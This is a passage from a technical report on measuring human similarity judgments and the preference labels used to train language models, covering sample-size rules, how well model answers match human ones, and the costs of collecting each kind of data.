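| One embedding for everyone | 1,000 | 6,600 | 66 |
| Shared positions, personal weights | 1,500 | 10,000 | 100 |
| A separate embedding for each person | 50,000 | 332,000 | 3,300 |

At the usual pace, 100 answers take about five minutes and 3,300 take more than two and a half hours. Nobody has shown that the rule holds for personal weights, and one person's errors don't average out as a crowd's do, so a pilot should allow for several times as many answers.

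Weights can only stretch or shrink whole dimensions. A person who thinks a whale is a fish needs a different position for the whale, and no change of weights will provide one. If a group differs in this way, it needs its own embedding. Muttenthaler and colleagues, whose VICE method assumes that everyone shares one, give a formula for a sufficient number of odd-one-out answers:

answers = (nd ln L + ln(1/δ)) / (2ε²)

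Here n is the number of items, d the number of dimensions and L the number of levels to which the researcher rounds each embedding weight. With that many answers, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that the error rate on new answers is less than ε above the rate on the training answers. For 100 items, ten dimensions, five levels, δ = 0.001 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 81,000 answers per group. This guarantee is cautious, and the rough rule gives about 3,300.

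A researcher can choose between these models by holding back some of each person's answers and checking which model predicts them best. If personal weights predict no better than the shared embedding, they are only fitting noise. This test requires each person to answer many questions, including some that everyone answers, and most large datasets weren't collected that way.

### Concepts beyond everyday objects

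The largest collections, THINGS and the ImageNet judgments, use photographs, mostly of things a person could point to. Word collections can include abstract concepts, but existing ones cover moral ideas poorly.

The 2,555 word triplets in *Cat, Rat, Meow* come from a larger set of 10,107, which contains 6,433 different words, including some abstract nouns. The abstract nouns appear mainly as options because the researchers took the reference words from the THINGS objects. They also limited most of the triplets to concrete nouns. For the smaller set, 1,322 people gave judgments, with an average of about 25 people per triplet. On a typical triplet, about 82 percent chose the more popular option, compared with about 58 percent if everyone had guessed. This is good agreement, but the figure combines concrete and abstract words. The question was also broad, because people deciding which word was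 closer in meaning could count either likeness, as between a cup and a mug, or association, as between a cup and coffee.

Muttenthaler and colleagues used a much larger collection of about 800,000 odd-one-out answers for 2,372 adjectives. People agreed less about adjectives than about objects, with a noise ceiling of 60.7 percent, compared with 67.3 percent for the early THINGS collection. A list this long probably includes words such as *honest* and *fair*, but random questions would rarely compare them with other moral words. If 50 of the adjectives were moral, only about seven of the 800,000 questions would contain three of them.

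Emotions have received more attention. *Taste Metaphors Ground Emotion Concepts Through the Shared Attribute of Valence* used the odd-one-out task with words for emotions, tastes and colours, so the format works for concepts that can't be photographed. Some of its questions, such as which of *green*, *envy* and *unripe* is the odd one out, have no obvious answer.

None of these collections includes a map of harm, fairness and honesty with measured reliability, so a developer who needs one should expect to collect the data for it. The results for politicians in Marti's study may be the best available guide to how people would judge these concepts. The chance that two people belonged to the same group was 13 to 33 percent for politicians, compared with 14 to 70 percent for animals. If moral concepts divide people as much as politicians do, an average over everyone will describe few people's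 judgments well.

Goodman's objection is also harder to avoid with moral concepts. Lying may resemble stealing because both are wrong, exaggeration because both use words, and keeping a secret because both can leave the other person with similar beliefs. A developer building a map of moral concepts should specify which kind of similarity people are judging, as Kim and colleagues did, and pilot the questions first. For example, 40 people from each group the system will serve could answer the same 100 questions twice, a week apart. If people's answers match their own much better than they match other people's, the developer should plan for personal or group weights before paying for a large set of judgments.

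## Using model answers in place of human ones

If a model answered similarity questions as people do, a researcher could map thousands of items while paying for very few human answers. Models don't yet match people that closely. On the THINGS questions, the accuracy of good recent models is about two thirds of the way from chance to the noise ceiling, while the accuracy of an embedding fitted to human answers is nearly nine tenths of the way.

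### Four ways to get similarities from a model

The most direct method is to give a model the same triplets that people would see, as words or photographs, and fit an embedding to its choices as usual. Each question should go in a separate request, because earlier answers in a conversation can influence later ones. Conde, Grandury and colleagues (2025), in *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox*, a guide to collecting word ratings from language models, suggest that researchers who send a whole list at once send it again in a different order. If the two sets of ratings correlate below 0.96, the answers probably depend on the order.

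Another method compares the model's internal representations of the items. The model represents each item as a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and the cosine similarity of two lists serves as the similarity of the items. This requires access to the model's internals, which companies don't provide for most commercial models.

A model's prompted answers and its internal representations can differ in how well they match human similarity judgments. *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (Du, Fu and colleagues, 2024) compared both with human judgments for 48 objects. For Qwen2-VL, a model that accepts pictures, prompted answers correlated with these judgments at 0.70 and internal representations at only 0.42. For Llama 3.1, which accepts only text, the figures were 0.51 and 0.49. The comparison is a little unfair to Qwen2-VL's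 internal representations, which came only from the part of the model that processes images.

A small sample of human answers can improve the internal representations by changing how much each part of them counts. *Human alignment of neural network representations* does this with a matrix W, which turns an item's list of numbers x into a new list Wx. The similarity of items i and j becomes

s(i, j) = (Wxᵢ)ᵀ(Wxⱼ)

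The researchers chose the matrix W that best predicted people's odd-one-out answers, with a penalty on large entries to limit overfitting. The same matrix works for any new photograph, so nobody has to judge it.

In the last method, people write a short description of each item instead of comparing items. A language model turns each description into a list of numbers, and similar lists indicate similar items. Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Human Similarity Judgments Using Large Language Models*, point out that the number of descriptions grows only in proportion to the number of items. Rating every pair of 50,000 images would take about 1.25 billion judgments, according to *Words are all you need?* (2022), whereas five descriptions of each image would take 250,000. But writing takes longer than clicking, and people may leave out a property that affects their judgments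 because it seems too obvious. Researchers also find workers using chatbots most often in free-text tasks.

### Early results, 2022 to 2024

The 2022 study of vision models compared their internal representations with the first 1.46 million THINGS answers, for which it reports a noise ceiling of 67.2 percent. A model's accuracy at classifying photographs was almost unrelated to how well it matched people (correlation 0.10). Size and architecture also made little difference. Training data and objective mattered much more, and models trained on captioned images or on large, varied collections did better than those trained on ImageNet alone.

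Reweighting with W substantially improved the match on new THINGS photographs. It also helped on two other collections, where people had arranged pictures on a screen, so the weights must reflect something that holds across tasks.

Suresh and colleagues then tested whether language models' answers were as consistent across tasks as people's. For the human data, 18 workers answered 200 triplet questions each, or 3,600 in total. A three-dimensional embedding fitted to 90 percent of these answers predicted 75 percent of the rest, which matched the average agreement between people. If two people agree 75 percent of the time on two-option questions, the noise ceiling is between 75 and 85 percent, depending on how evenly people split on each question. The human embedding was therefore within ten percentage points of the ceiling.

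GPT-3 listed features, answered triplet questions and rated pairs for the same 30 items, and two smaller models did the last two tasks. Each resulting structure resembled the human one fairly well, but a single model's structures agreed with each other across tasks less than people's did, so a map made from such answers depends heavily on the question format. Newer models may be more consistent, since these are old and weak by current standards. A researcher can check a model's consistency by asking it a sample of the questions in two formats.

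Du and colleagues collected model answers on the scale of THINGS, with 4.7 million odd-one-out answers from ChatGPT-3.5, which was given descriptions of the objects, and as many from Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which was given photographs. They fitted SPoSE to each set and chose to keep 66 dimensions to match the human embedding. Of these, 31 for ChatGPT and 42 for Gemini correlated above 0.4 with a human dimension. Neither model had dimensions for particular colours, such as red or black, which people do use. ChatGPT's answers also depended on fewer properties per object. Its embedding needed 3 to 8 dimensions per object to keep 95 to 99 percent of its performance, while the human embedding needed 7 to 13.

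The study's embeddings predicted 56.7 percent of ChatGPT's answers and 63.4 percent of Gemini's, against ceilings of 65.1 and 73.8 percent. These figures measure how well each embedding predicted the same model's other answers, not how often either model agreed with people. The ceilings come from asking each model the same questions 14 to 25 times. They are surprisingly low for models set to answer with almost no randomness, which suggests that a single answer from a model can be unreliable too.

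Similar answers can also have different causes. In *Dimensions Underlying the Representational Alignment of Deep Neural Networks with Humans* (2024), Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues derived 20 million odd-one-out answers from VGG-16, a model trained to classify photographs. The embedding fitted to these answers had 70 dimensions, and the human one, fitted in the same way, had 68. Raters judged that the human dimensions mostly reflected what objects are or do, while the model's more often reflected how they look. A person may pair two green vegetables because they are vegetables, and a model may pair them because they are green, so the two may disagree when one of the objects is a green car.

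### Recent scores against the noise ceiling

A model trained without pictures can predict many human judgments about photographs. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, gave Llama 3 70B a series of definitions paired with the right words, followed by a new definition, and recorded the model's internal representation of the new one. Similarities between these representations predicted 52.4 percent of the human answers in THINGS, compared with 43.5 percent for an older method that gives every word a fixed list of numbers.

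Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared text-only models with people on about 4,442 concepts in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*. The models matched people on features unrelated to the senses and movement, but not on features that depend on them. Text-only models are therefore poor substitutes for people in judging textures, smells or tools.

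*Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, October 2025) examined what makes a model's representations more like people's. The researchers gave each of 77 open models 35,000 anchored triplets about 128 THINGS objects. They based that number on the dn log2(n) rule, which gives about 26,900 for 128 items in 30 dimensions. Models trained to follow instructions matched the human embedding clearly better than models without that training. The number of parameters had little influence, although it ranged from 100 million to 42 billion. The scores measure how much of the variation in the human embedding each model's embedding explained, so they rank the models but can't be compared with a noise ceiling for individual answers.

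*Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) reports a somewhat larger role for model size. Four newer models, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, matched people's patterns of ratings more closely than GPT-3.5 did. Model size explained about 16 percent of the variation in how similar the models were to individual raters.

Two studies from the second half of 2026 tested models directly against human answers to THINGS questions. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) gave 500 questions to 45 models, including 23 commercial ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition via Behavior-Derived Semantic Dimensions* (E, Du and colleagues, 2026) used 453,642 questions and several open models. Its comparisons included Centaur, a language model trained on people's choices in psychology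 experiments.

The last column of the table shows how much of the distance from chance accuracy (33.3 percent) to the noise ceiling each model covers. The ceiling is 67.7 percent for Llama 3 and 68.7 percent for the other models.

| Source of the predictions | Method | Accuracy | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained to classify photographs | Internal representations | 42.6% | 26% |
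| CLIP, trained on captioned photographs | Internal representations | 49.8% | 47% |
| Llama 3 70B | Internal representations | 52.4% | 56% |
| Centaur | Prompted | 52.0% | 53% |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | Prompted for an immediate answer | 37.1% | 11% |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | Prompted to reason first | 55.4% | 62% |
| GPT-5.5 | Prompted | 56.2% | 65% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, after training on human answers | Reasons first | 57.0% | 67% |
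| SPoSE, fitted to human answers | – | 64.1% | 87% |

Athreya and Malladi compare their scores with how consistent THINGS workers were with themselves (86.3 percent), which isn't a fair target for a model that has to predict other people's answers. But they also describe the correct answer to each question as the most common human choice. If several people answered each question, a perfect model could score well above 68.7 percent, and the study's three models would fall further short of the maximum than the table shows.

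All three sizes of Qwen3-VL did much better when prompted to reason before answering, and the largest gained 18 points. But when E and colleagues told the smallest model which property mattered most for each question, its accuracy fell from 53.4 to 49.0 percent. Du and colleagues had expected that pointing a model to the property people use would help.

Newer versions weren't reliably better. GPT-5 scored 53.1 percent, GPT-5.4 scored 39.2 and GPT-5.5 scored 56.2, each with an uncertainty of up to 4.4 points. Always choosing the object in the most common position would have scored 39 percent. Researchers should therefore retest each new version of a model before using it.

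### What a good average can hide

Models look more human when many answers are averaged than when answers are compared one at a time. Qwen2.5-VL, an earlier model that E and colleagues also tested, matched 56.6 percent of individual human answers, but its similarities for 48 objects correlated with people's at 0.73. Those objects came from different categories, so the correlation mostly reflects broad distinctions, such as animals versus vehicles. SPoSE reached 0.90 on the same kind of test.

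A model's errors on rare items have almost no effect on its overall score. Suppose a collection of 1,000 items includes 50 from a culture that the model represents poorly. About 0.7 percent of random questions contain two or more of the 50. If the model's accuracy is 62 percent on other questions and falls to chance on these, its overall score drops by 0.2 percentage points. The 2022 study found weaknesses of this kind when it sorted THINGS questions by the property that decided the answer. Vision models did well on food and animals but poorly on sports-related and royal objects.

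The same problem appears in text with figurative language. Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models*, asked 211 students and several models to rate 240 sentences on 40 questions, such as whether a sentence was sarcastic. When the researchers averaged the ratings for each type of sentence, GPT-4's averages correlated with people's at about 0.6 to 0.9. When they compared how far apart individual sentences were in their ratings, all the models agreed with people less than two groups of people agreed with each other. Agreement was especially weak for idioms and Gen Z slang such as "This food is gas". For Llama 3.2, a small model, the correlation was 0.29 for slang and close to zero for sarcasm.

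The size of that gap is uncertain, because the study reports agreement between groups of people as 0.95 to 1.00 in one place and 0.75 to 0.85 in another. GPT-4's range was about 0.5 to 0.85, so it may be close to the human level for some types of sentence and far below it for others. A larger model may not help, since Gemma models with 9 billion to 31 billion parameters gave similar results.

Scores can also vary with the kind of item. In the benchmark by Li and colleagues, models that handle both pictures and text agreed with people most when comparing pictures with pictures and least when comparing words with words. Text-only models did better on the word comparisons. The benchmark has about nine human answers per word comparison and ten per picture comparison, enough for a rough noise ceiling. It has only 1.4 per comparison of a picture with a word, which is too few to tell whether a low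 score comes from the models or from disagreement between people.

On contested questions, a model that always gives the majority answer gets the highest possible score but still misrepresents people, because a map made from its answers would show no disagreement. Making the model's answers more random would add variation, but wouldn't show which people prefer which answer or whether they would give the same answer next week.

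### Why model answers can't reveal a model's own errors

Much of the interest in similarity judgments for AI alignment comes from the hope of finding where a model's concepts differ from people's. Model answers can't reveal those differences. If a developer tests a model against a map built from its own answers, the model will look almost perfectly human, whatever its faults.

A second model's answers can only partly replace human ones as the standard for testing a model. Suppose each model gives the majority human answer on 90 of 100 questions. If both give the same wrong answers on the same ten questions, they agree on all 100 and the test finds no errors. If they are wrong on different questions, they agree on only 80, and the first model seems to make 20 errors instead of ten. The developer can't tell from the agreement rate alone how many errors the first model makes.

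Different models are quite likely to make the same errors. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, review evidence that separately trained models arrange concepts similarly, even when one learns from text and another from pictures. They discuss whether this reflects something deep about meaning or only the models' similar methods and human-made data. Either way, agreement between two models is weak evidence that their answers match people's.

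Published human data can be misleading too. The THINGS answers are public, so a model may have seen some of them in training. Conde and colleagues warn that outsiders can't check this when a model's training data is secret. A safer test uses new questions about new items, with precautions against workers who secretly use AI.

### The human answers still needed

Human judgments are still needed for calibration (choosing a model and prompt and adjusting the model's similarities) and for a separate test. *Large Language Models for Psycholinguistic Plausibility Pretesting* (2024) used human ratings to calibrate models for a simpler task, rating how plausible sentences are. The researchers used human ratings for a tenth of the sentences or 15 sentences, whichever was more, and picked the model and prompt that best matched them. They could also fit a straight line to convert model ratings into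 estimates of human ones.

For similarity judgments, the size of the calibration set depends more on how much the researcher wants to adjust. Suppose a model describes each of 1,000 items with 768 numbers, and the researcher learns one weight per number. The dn log2(n) rule amounts to about ten triplets per weight, which gives 7,700 triplets, or about 3,800 odd-one-out answers. A full matrix W has 590,000 entries, and would need almost three million answers by the same rule. The penalty on large entries reduces that number, but learning one weight per number is safer with a small sample. Nobody has tested the rule for this purpose, so the researcher should check whether accuracy is still rising as answers are added.

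The size of the test set depends on the precision required. With one answer to each of n questions, the 95 percent margin of error on a model's accuracy is at most

1.96 / (2√n)

This is 4.4 points for 500 questions and 2 points for 2,400. To estimate the noise ceiling, the researcher can again put each of 200 random questions to 20 people.

Random questions will miss failures on small groups of items, so the researcher should list the groups where the model is most likely to fail and test each one separately. For a group of 50 items, asking 20 people each of 100 questions drawn entirely from within the group would give its noise ceiling to within about 3.4 points. The margin on the model's accuracy could be as large as 10 points, which is still small enough to detect a fall from 60 percent to guessing. The table adds up the answers for 1,000 items with five such groups.

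| Purpose | Questions | People per question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a prompt and fitting weights | 3,800 | 1 | 3,800 |
| Overall accuracy | 2,400 | 1 | 2,400 |
| Overall noise ceiling | 200 | 20 | 4,000 |
| Accuracy and ceiling in five groups | 500 | 20 | 10,000 |
| Total | 6,900 | | 20,200 |

By the same rule, a full human map of 1,000 items in 66 dimensions would need about 330,000 answers, so the smaller job needs about 6 percent as many. If the map has to represent several populations, such as speakers of different languages, each needs its own test. Each extra population adds about 16,000 answers, or 20,000 if it also needs its own weights.

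The calibration and test questions should not overlap. If the method will later be used on new items, the test items should also be new. The 2022 study followed this rule by dividing the objects into two sets before fitting W.

If a model comes close to the human ceiling overall and in every group, the researcher can use its answers for the rest of the map. If it fails in one group, people can answer the questions about that group. Given the scores in the table of THINGS results, most researchers should expect to need more human answers than the minimum. Even then, the researcher could give adaptive sampling a better start by using the model's map to choose the first few thousand questions, then replacing it as human answers come in.

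## Costing a similarity collection and a preference collection

For either kind of data, a buyer can estimate the total cost with one formula:

cost = N × (t / 3600) × w × (1 + f) / (1 − x) + S

N is the number of usable answers, including any repeats for measuring reliability. Each answer takes t seconds, w is hourly pay, and f is the platform's fee as a share of that pay. S is the cost of staff and software, and x is the share of answers the buyer expects to discard. Dividing by 1 − x accounts for the discarded answers. For example, a buyer who discards 15 percent has to pay for about 118 answers to keep 100.

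### What THINGS cost

Hebart and colleagues paid $0.10 for each task of 20 questions, or half a cent an answer. They collected 5,517,400 answers, so wages came to about $27,600, assuming they also paid for the answers they later excluded. The median answer took 2.85 seconds, and the next question appeared half a second later. At that pace, the collection took about 5,100 hours and workers earned $5.38 an hour. The true hourly rate was probably lower, because slow answers raise the average time above the median.

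At $12 an hour, the same work would cost about $61,500 in wages, plus a platform fee. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate-speech labelling, lists a fee of £77.92 on £234 of pay, or one third, for the recruitment site Prolific. Adding a third brings the cost of THINGS to about $82,000, or 1.7 cents per usable answer. The next table applies that price per answer to collections of other sizes from earlier sections.

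| Collection | Usable answers | Cost without staff |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrating and testing a model's map of 1,000 items | 20,200 | $350 |
| Full human map of 1,000 items in 66 dimensions | 330,000 | $5,800 |
| First round for the 1,854 THINGS objects | 660,000 | $11,500 |
| First THINGS collection | 1.46 million | $25,500 |
| Full THINGS collection | 4.70 million | $82,000 |

Staff time can cost more than the answers. Suppose a researcher who costs $60 an hour spends 300 hours building the task, dealing with workers, screening answers and fitting embeddings. That adds $18,000, which is about a fifth of the cost of repeating THINGS but three times the cost of the answers for a 1,000-item map. Reusing someone else's software could therefore save a lot on a small collection, where a cheaper question format saves little.

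### What a preference label costs

The price of a preference label depends mostly on how much the labeller has to read. The figures in the table come from four studies and exclude vendor profit.

| Study | What people compared | Time per label | Pay per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Skywork-Reward-V2* | Two chatbot replies | 10 seconds to 5 minutes | $0.10–0.70 |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | Two replies to the person's own question | About 3 minutes, with preparation | At least $0.74 |
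| Banerjee and colleagues | Two chatbot replies | – | $1.30 (estimate) |
| CH-Wang and colleagues | Two long answers about a document | 7 minutes | $1.40 at $12 an hour |

The cost range in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a paper on a family of reward models, is an estimate for a team of fewer than 20 trained annotators. They produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months. Some of the researchers also labelled without pay, so the full cost may have been higher.

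*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) paid people on Prolific $14 an hour, for sessions of about 30 minutes, to judge whether a chatbot's replies improved when it knew personal facts about them. It excluded 151 of 972 judgments (15.5 percent, close to the 14.8 percent in THINGS), which left 821 from 87 people. It used only the 291 clear preferences to train and test its model, so the pay was about $2.10 per label used, compared with $0.74 per judgment kept.

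*Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) takes its $1.30 figure from an older project that spent at least $60,000 on crowdworkers for about 39,000 to 45,000 samples. That figure is a rough guide to what a new collection would cost, but it doesn't show what developers paid for existing ones.

*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) reports the longest time, an average of 419 seconds to choose the better of two long answers. In THINGS, people gave 125 odd-one-out answers in the same time. The difference comes from the amount of reading, not from asking about preference. Picking the odd one out of three such answers would require 50% more reading, and each judgment might take ten and a half minutes. At that rate, a similarity map of chatbot replies built from 330,000 judgments would cost about $1.1 million,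 compared with $5,800 for photographs.

Once people have read two long answers, they can give more information in little extra time. When CH-Wang and colleagues also asked people to highlight passages they liked or disliked and give reasons, the time rose from 419 to 455 seconds. A language model then rewrote each disliked passage, which turned one comparison into an average of 10.4 pairs of better and worse text. Human judges preferred the model trained on these rewrites to one trained on ordinary comparisons, although the test was small and the size of the gain is uncertain. Like the triplets from one grid of photographs, the pairs from one comparison aren't independent, so they provide less information than ten separate labels.

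### A large dataset and a vendor contract

Skilled labellers and repeated labels raise costs quickly. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes NVIDIA's public collection of 40,476 comparisons. Three to five people judged each comparison, and more than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part. Labellers of science questions needed a relevant degree, and labellers of code needed work experience in software engineering.

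The average comparison has 2,638 characters of earlier conversation and two replies of about 1,695 characters each, roughly 1,000 English words in total. Reading this once takes about four minutes, and the labellers also had to check facts and justify their choice in writing. If each judgment took as long as in the study by CH-Wang and colleagues, and four people judged each comparison, the dataset took about 18,800 hours. That is more than three times the work in THINGS, for less than one percent as many usable data points. Wages would come to about $226,000 at $12 an hour, or $754,000 at $40, a more plausible rate for specialists. Both figures exclude the two vendors' charges and the wages for comparisons that Wang and colleagues discarded.

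Large developers usually buy labels through such vendors. Lambert estimates that a smaller contract costs about $500,000, with the data delivered in weekly batches over about six weeks. The first batches are mostly used to sort out the instructions, and buyers can expect to discard more of them than of the later ones. By the fourth or fifth week, the data should be visibly improving the model. A team without a working training process may be unable to tell whether it is, but still has to accept the remaining batches.

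A budget of $500,000 would pay for about 385,000 labels at $1.30 each, or about 27,000 comparisons at $40 an hour with four people per comparison. A vendor's price list isn't enough to determine which estimate is more accurate, because it doesn't show how many labels will be usable. Lambert reports that vendors often discount the first batches to attract customers, so an early quote may be lower than the later price. Default contract terms often forbid releasing the data, which can make it harder to share the cost with other researchers.

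### Comparing agreement

A buyer might hope to compare reliability by setting the agreement rates side by side. But two people choosing at random between two replies agree half the time, while two people choosing the odd one out of three agree a third of the time. A common correction, called kappa, measures how far agreement rises above chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

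A kappa of 0 means that people agree no more than they would by chance, and 1 means that they always agree.

A buyer also has to convert the THINGS noise ceilings into agreement between two people. If 68 percent of people choose the most popular answer on every question and the rest split evenly between the other two answers, two people agree 0.68² + 0.16² + 0.16² = 51 percent of the time. Agreement is higher if some questions are much clearer than others, but it can't exceed 68 percent.

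| Judgment | Options | Agreement | Chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd one out (THINGS) | 3 | 51–68% | 33% | 0.27–0.52 |
| More helpful reply (Banerjee) | 2 | 80% | 52% | 0.58 |
| Better summary (Banerjee) | 2 | 60% | 49% | 0.21 |
| Better reply, or no preference (Dsouza) | 3 | 59% | 36% | 0.36 |
| More persuasive argument (*STATe-of-Thoughts*) | 2 | 56% | 50% | 0.12 |

The two figures from Banerjee and colleagues are imprecise because they come from two of the researchers judging 50 comparisons per task. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025), 33 people from a graduate course judged 720 pairs of replies, two people per pair. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) has the lowest agreement, on a question where taste plays a large part. On this evidence, neither kind of judgment is clearly more reliable. The subject and the choice of questions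 seem to matter more, since people will agree more often about replies from a strong and a weak model than about two replies from the same model.

How ties are counted can also change the agreement rate a great deal. In the study by Dsouza and Kovatchev, agreement rises from 59 to 81 percent if "no preference" counts as agreeing with anything. Chance agreement also rises, to 68 percent, so the improvement is much smaller than it looks. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), which compares research ideas, two people gave exactly the same answer 44 percent of the time and answers that didn't contradict each other 90 percent of the time. A buyer should ask which definition of agreement a rate uses.

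Filtering has a similar effect. HelpSteer3-Preference has a kappa of 0.89, which would be remarkably high for raw labels. But Wang and colleagues calculated it after keeping only the three closest judgments for each comparison, and they used a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses. Suppose five people score a pair on a scale from −3 (the first reply is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), and their scores are −2, −1, 1, 2 and 2. The filter keeps 1, 2 and 2 and drops the two scores that favored the first reply. This may produce cleaner training data, but the resulting kappa shows little about how much people agree.

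People also change their minds. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants judged 75 of the same pairs again after three days and chose the same reply 68 percent of the time. With only 75 comparisons, that figure has a margin of error of at least ten points. The rate was 74 percent for strong preferences and 59 percent for slight ones. The comparable figure for THINGS is 86 percent, but those judgments were repeated after only about a minute.

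Some of these changes may not be random. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examines cases where one person scored identical content differently at different times. It classifies about a third of the cases as preferences people constructed while answering, and only one case as a real preference that had not yet settled. If a preference didn't exist before the question, buying more labels of the same kind won't reveal it. Similarity judgments could have the same problem when people have never thought about how the items compare.

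Agreement may fall further when the labeller isn't the user. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), people agreed on 94 percent of comparisons for ordinary requests but only 40 percent for requests tailored to a particular user. The samples were small, but the labellers had to judge for someone whose tastes they might not share.

### How long the data stays useful

Preference labels become less useful as the model changes. Training moves the language model towards replies that its reward model scores highly, and these may look less and less like the ones people judged. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this drift and a partial remedy, which is to retrain the reward model on the old labels, giving more weight to replies that the current model would be likely to write. This improved results on summaries and chatbot replies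 without new labels, but it can't help with kinds of reply that the old labels don't cover.

Models often learn less from labels on another model's replies than from labels on their own. In *CroCo* (2026), a 9-billion-parameter model improved in 10 of 14 settings when it learned from preferences between its own outputs. When it learned from a smaller model's outputs, the gains were at most 1.7 points and often close to zero or negative. For this reason, Lambert advises developers to collect labels on replies from the current family of models.

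*InCo-DPO* (2025), however, reports that a lightly trained model learned more from a much stronger model's outputs than from its own, although two more fully trained models did better with their own. Old labels can also remain useful for years. The replies in HelpSteer3-Preference come from 17 models that were popular in August 2024, but 10,000 of its comparisons still greatly improved newer models in the 2026 experiments by Banerjee and colleagues. Labels about facts probably age fastest. HelpSteer3-Preference annotators, for example, were instructed to check whether a reply was out of date as of July 2024.

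A developer may want fresh labels every few weeks. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of Meta's model for social chat on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger between January 2024 and September 2025, or about one every six weeks. After each release, the team gathered new conversations, had annotators compare replies, and trained new reward models. Lambert's example contract also lasts six weeks.

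Similarity judgments of photographs don't depend on any model's outputs, so they stay useful much longer than preference judgments. Researchers in 2026 were still testing new models against THINGS answers that people gave years earlier, though the THINGS data covers only the objects on its list. Similarity judgments of chatbot replies would become outdated as new models wrote different replies.

### How each bill grows

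The next table shows what a buyer would pay for four kinds of change, at 1.7 cents per odd-one-out answer and $1.30 per preference label. The number of answers for new items comes from the rule of thumb in the section on sample size, which gives about 360 per object for THINGS. The 10,000 preference labels are illustrative, based on the largest human dataset in the main comparisons by Banerjee and colleagues.

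| Change | Similarity map of 1,854 photographs | Preference labels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 new items | 36,000 answers, about $600 | None if the reward model already scores such items well |
| A new group of users with its own views | 660,000 answers, $11,500 | 10,000 labels, $13,000 |
| A new model to test | No new human answers | 2,400 comparisons, $3,100 |
| A new model to train | No new human answers | 10,000 labels, $13,000 |

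A reward model can score a reply that nobody has judged, while a basic similarity map has no position for a new item. Researchers can reduce the map's disadvantage by learning similarity from features, as described earlier. Preference labels become expensive when models change often. At $13,000 a version, 15 versions would cost $195,000 in wages, compared with $82,000 for repeating THINGS once.

Individual users are cheaper to add to a similarity map. If people share the same item positions and differ only in their weights, each person would need to give roughly 100 odd-one-out answers for a map of 100 items, according to the earlier estimate. Those answers would cost about $1.70, little more than one preference label, but they wouldn't show which outputs the person prefers.

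### AI feedback

Developers can also have a language model choose the better reply, which costs far less than asking a person. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a few people write principles, and the model applies them to as many pairs as the developer can afford. According to Lambert, many new teams use AI feedback or ready-made reward models because collecting human labels from scratch is so demanding.

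Banerjee and colleagues compared human and AI preference labels at equal cost. They generated conversations with one open model and had another choose the better reply by majority vote over 32 attempts. Each AI-labelled pair cost about one cent for general requests and two cents for summaries, so the $1.30 price of one human label would buy about 130 AI-labelled pairs for general requests. They then trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on each kind of data.

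At every budget up to $1,000, the AI-labelled data matched or beat all the human data on general requests, and most of the gain came from the first few hundred dollars. With $13,000 of human data, two of the three models did better than they had with any amount of AI-labelled data. On summaries, human data never did as well as the AI-labelled data. One model that could already summarise fairly well got worse with a little human data, and needed about $7,800 of it to return to its original performance.

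The comparison probably overstates the advantage of AI labels. The human datasets contained older replies, while the AI-labelled dataset contained replies from a newer model. The first stage of training taught each model to imitate the preferred replies, so the result reflects the quality of the replies as well as the labels. Another language model judged the results, although it agreed with two people about as often as they agreed with each other. And $13,000 is much less than a $500,000 contract, so the experiment doesn't show what happens at the scale of a large developer.

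Simply mixing human and AI labels usually gave worse results than using the better of the two sources alone. Even when 95 percent of a $13,000 budget went on human labels, the mixture contained about 64,000 AI-labelled pairs and only 9,500 human-labelled ones.

Human labels were more useful when they guided the AI labels. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, annotators checked a small share of the pairs, and a language model labelled others after seeing similar examples that people had checked. After eight rounds, the reward model averaged 83.0 across a set of standard tests. It scored 74.5 without the human examples and 72.2 without any filtering. The paper suggests splitting a $50,000 budget between 50,000 human labels at $0.50 each, 500,000 guided AI labels at $0.05 and several million automatic checks at $0.01. The first two items alone would use the whole budget. A split that fits would be 50,000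 human labels, 300,000 guided AI labels and a million automatic checks.

AI judges also agree with one another more than people do. This can make their labels look better than they are, because the models may share the same mistakes. *TaP* (2025) found agreement above 90 percent between language models on 300 comparisons, and close to 80 percent between people. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), however, pairs of AI annotators gave conflicting safety labels to 10 to 20 percent of samples.

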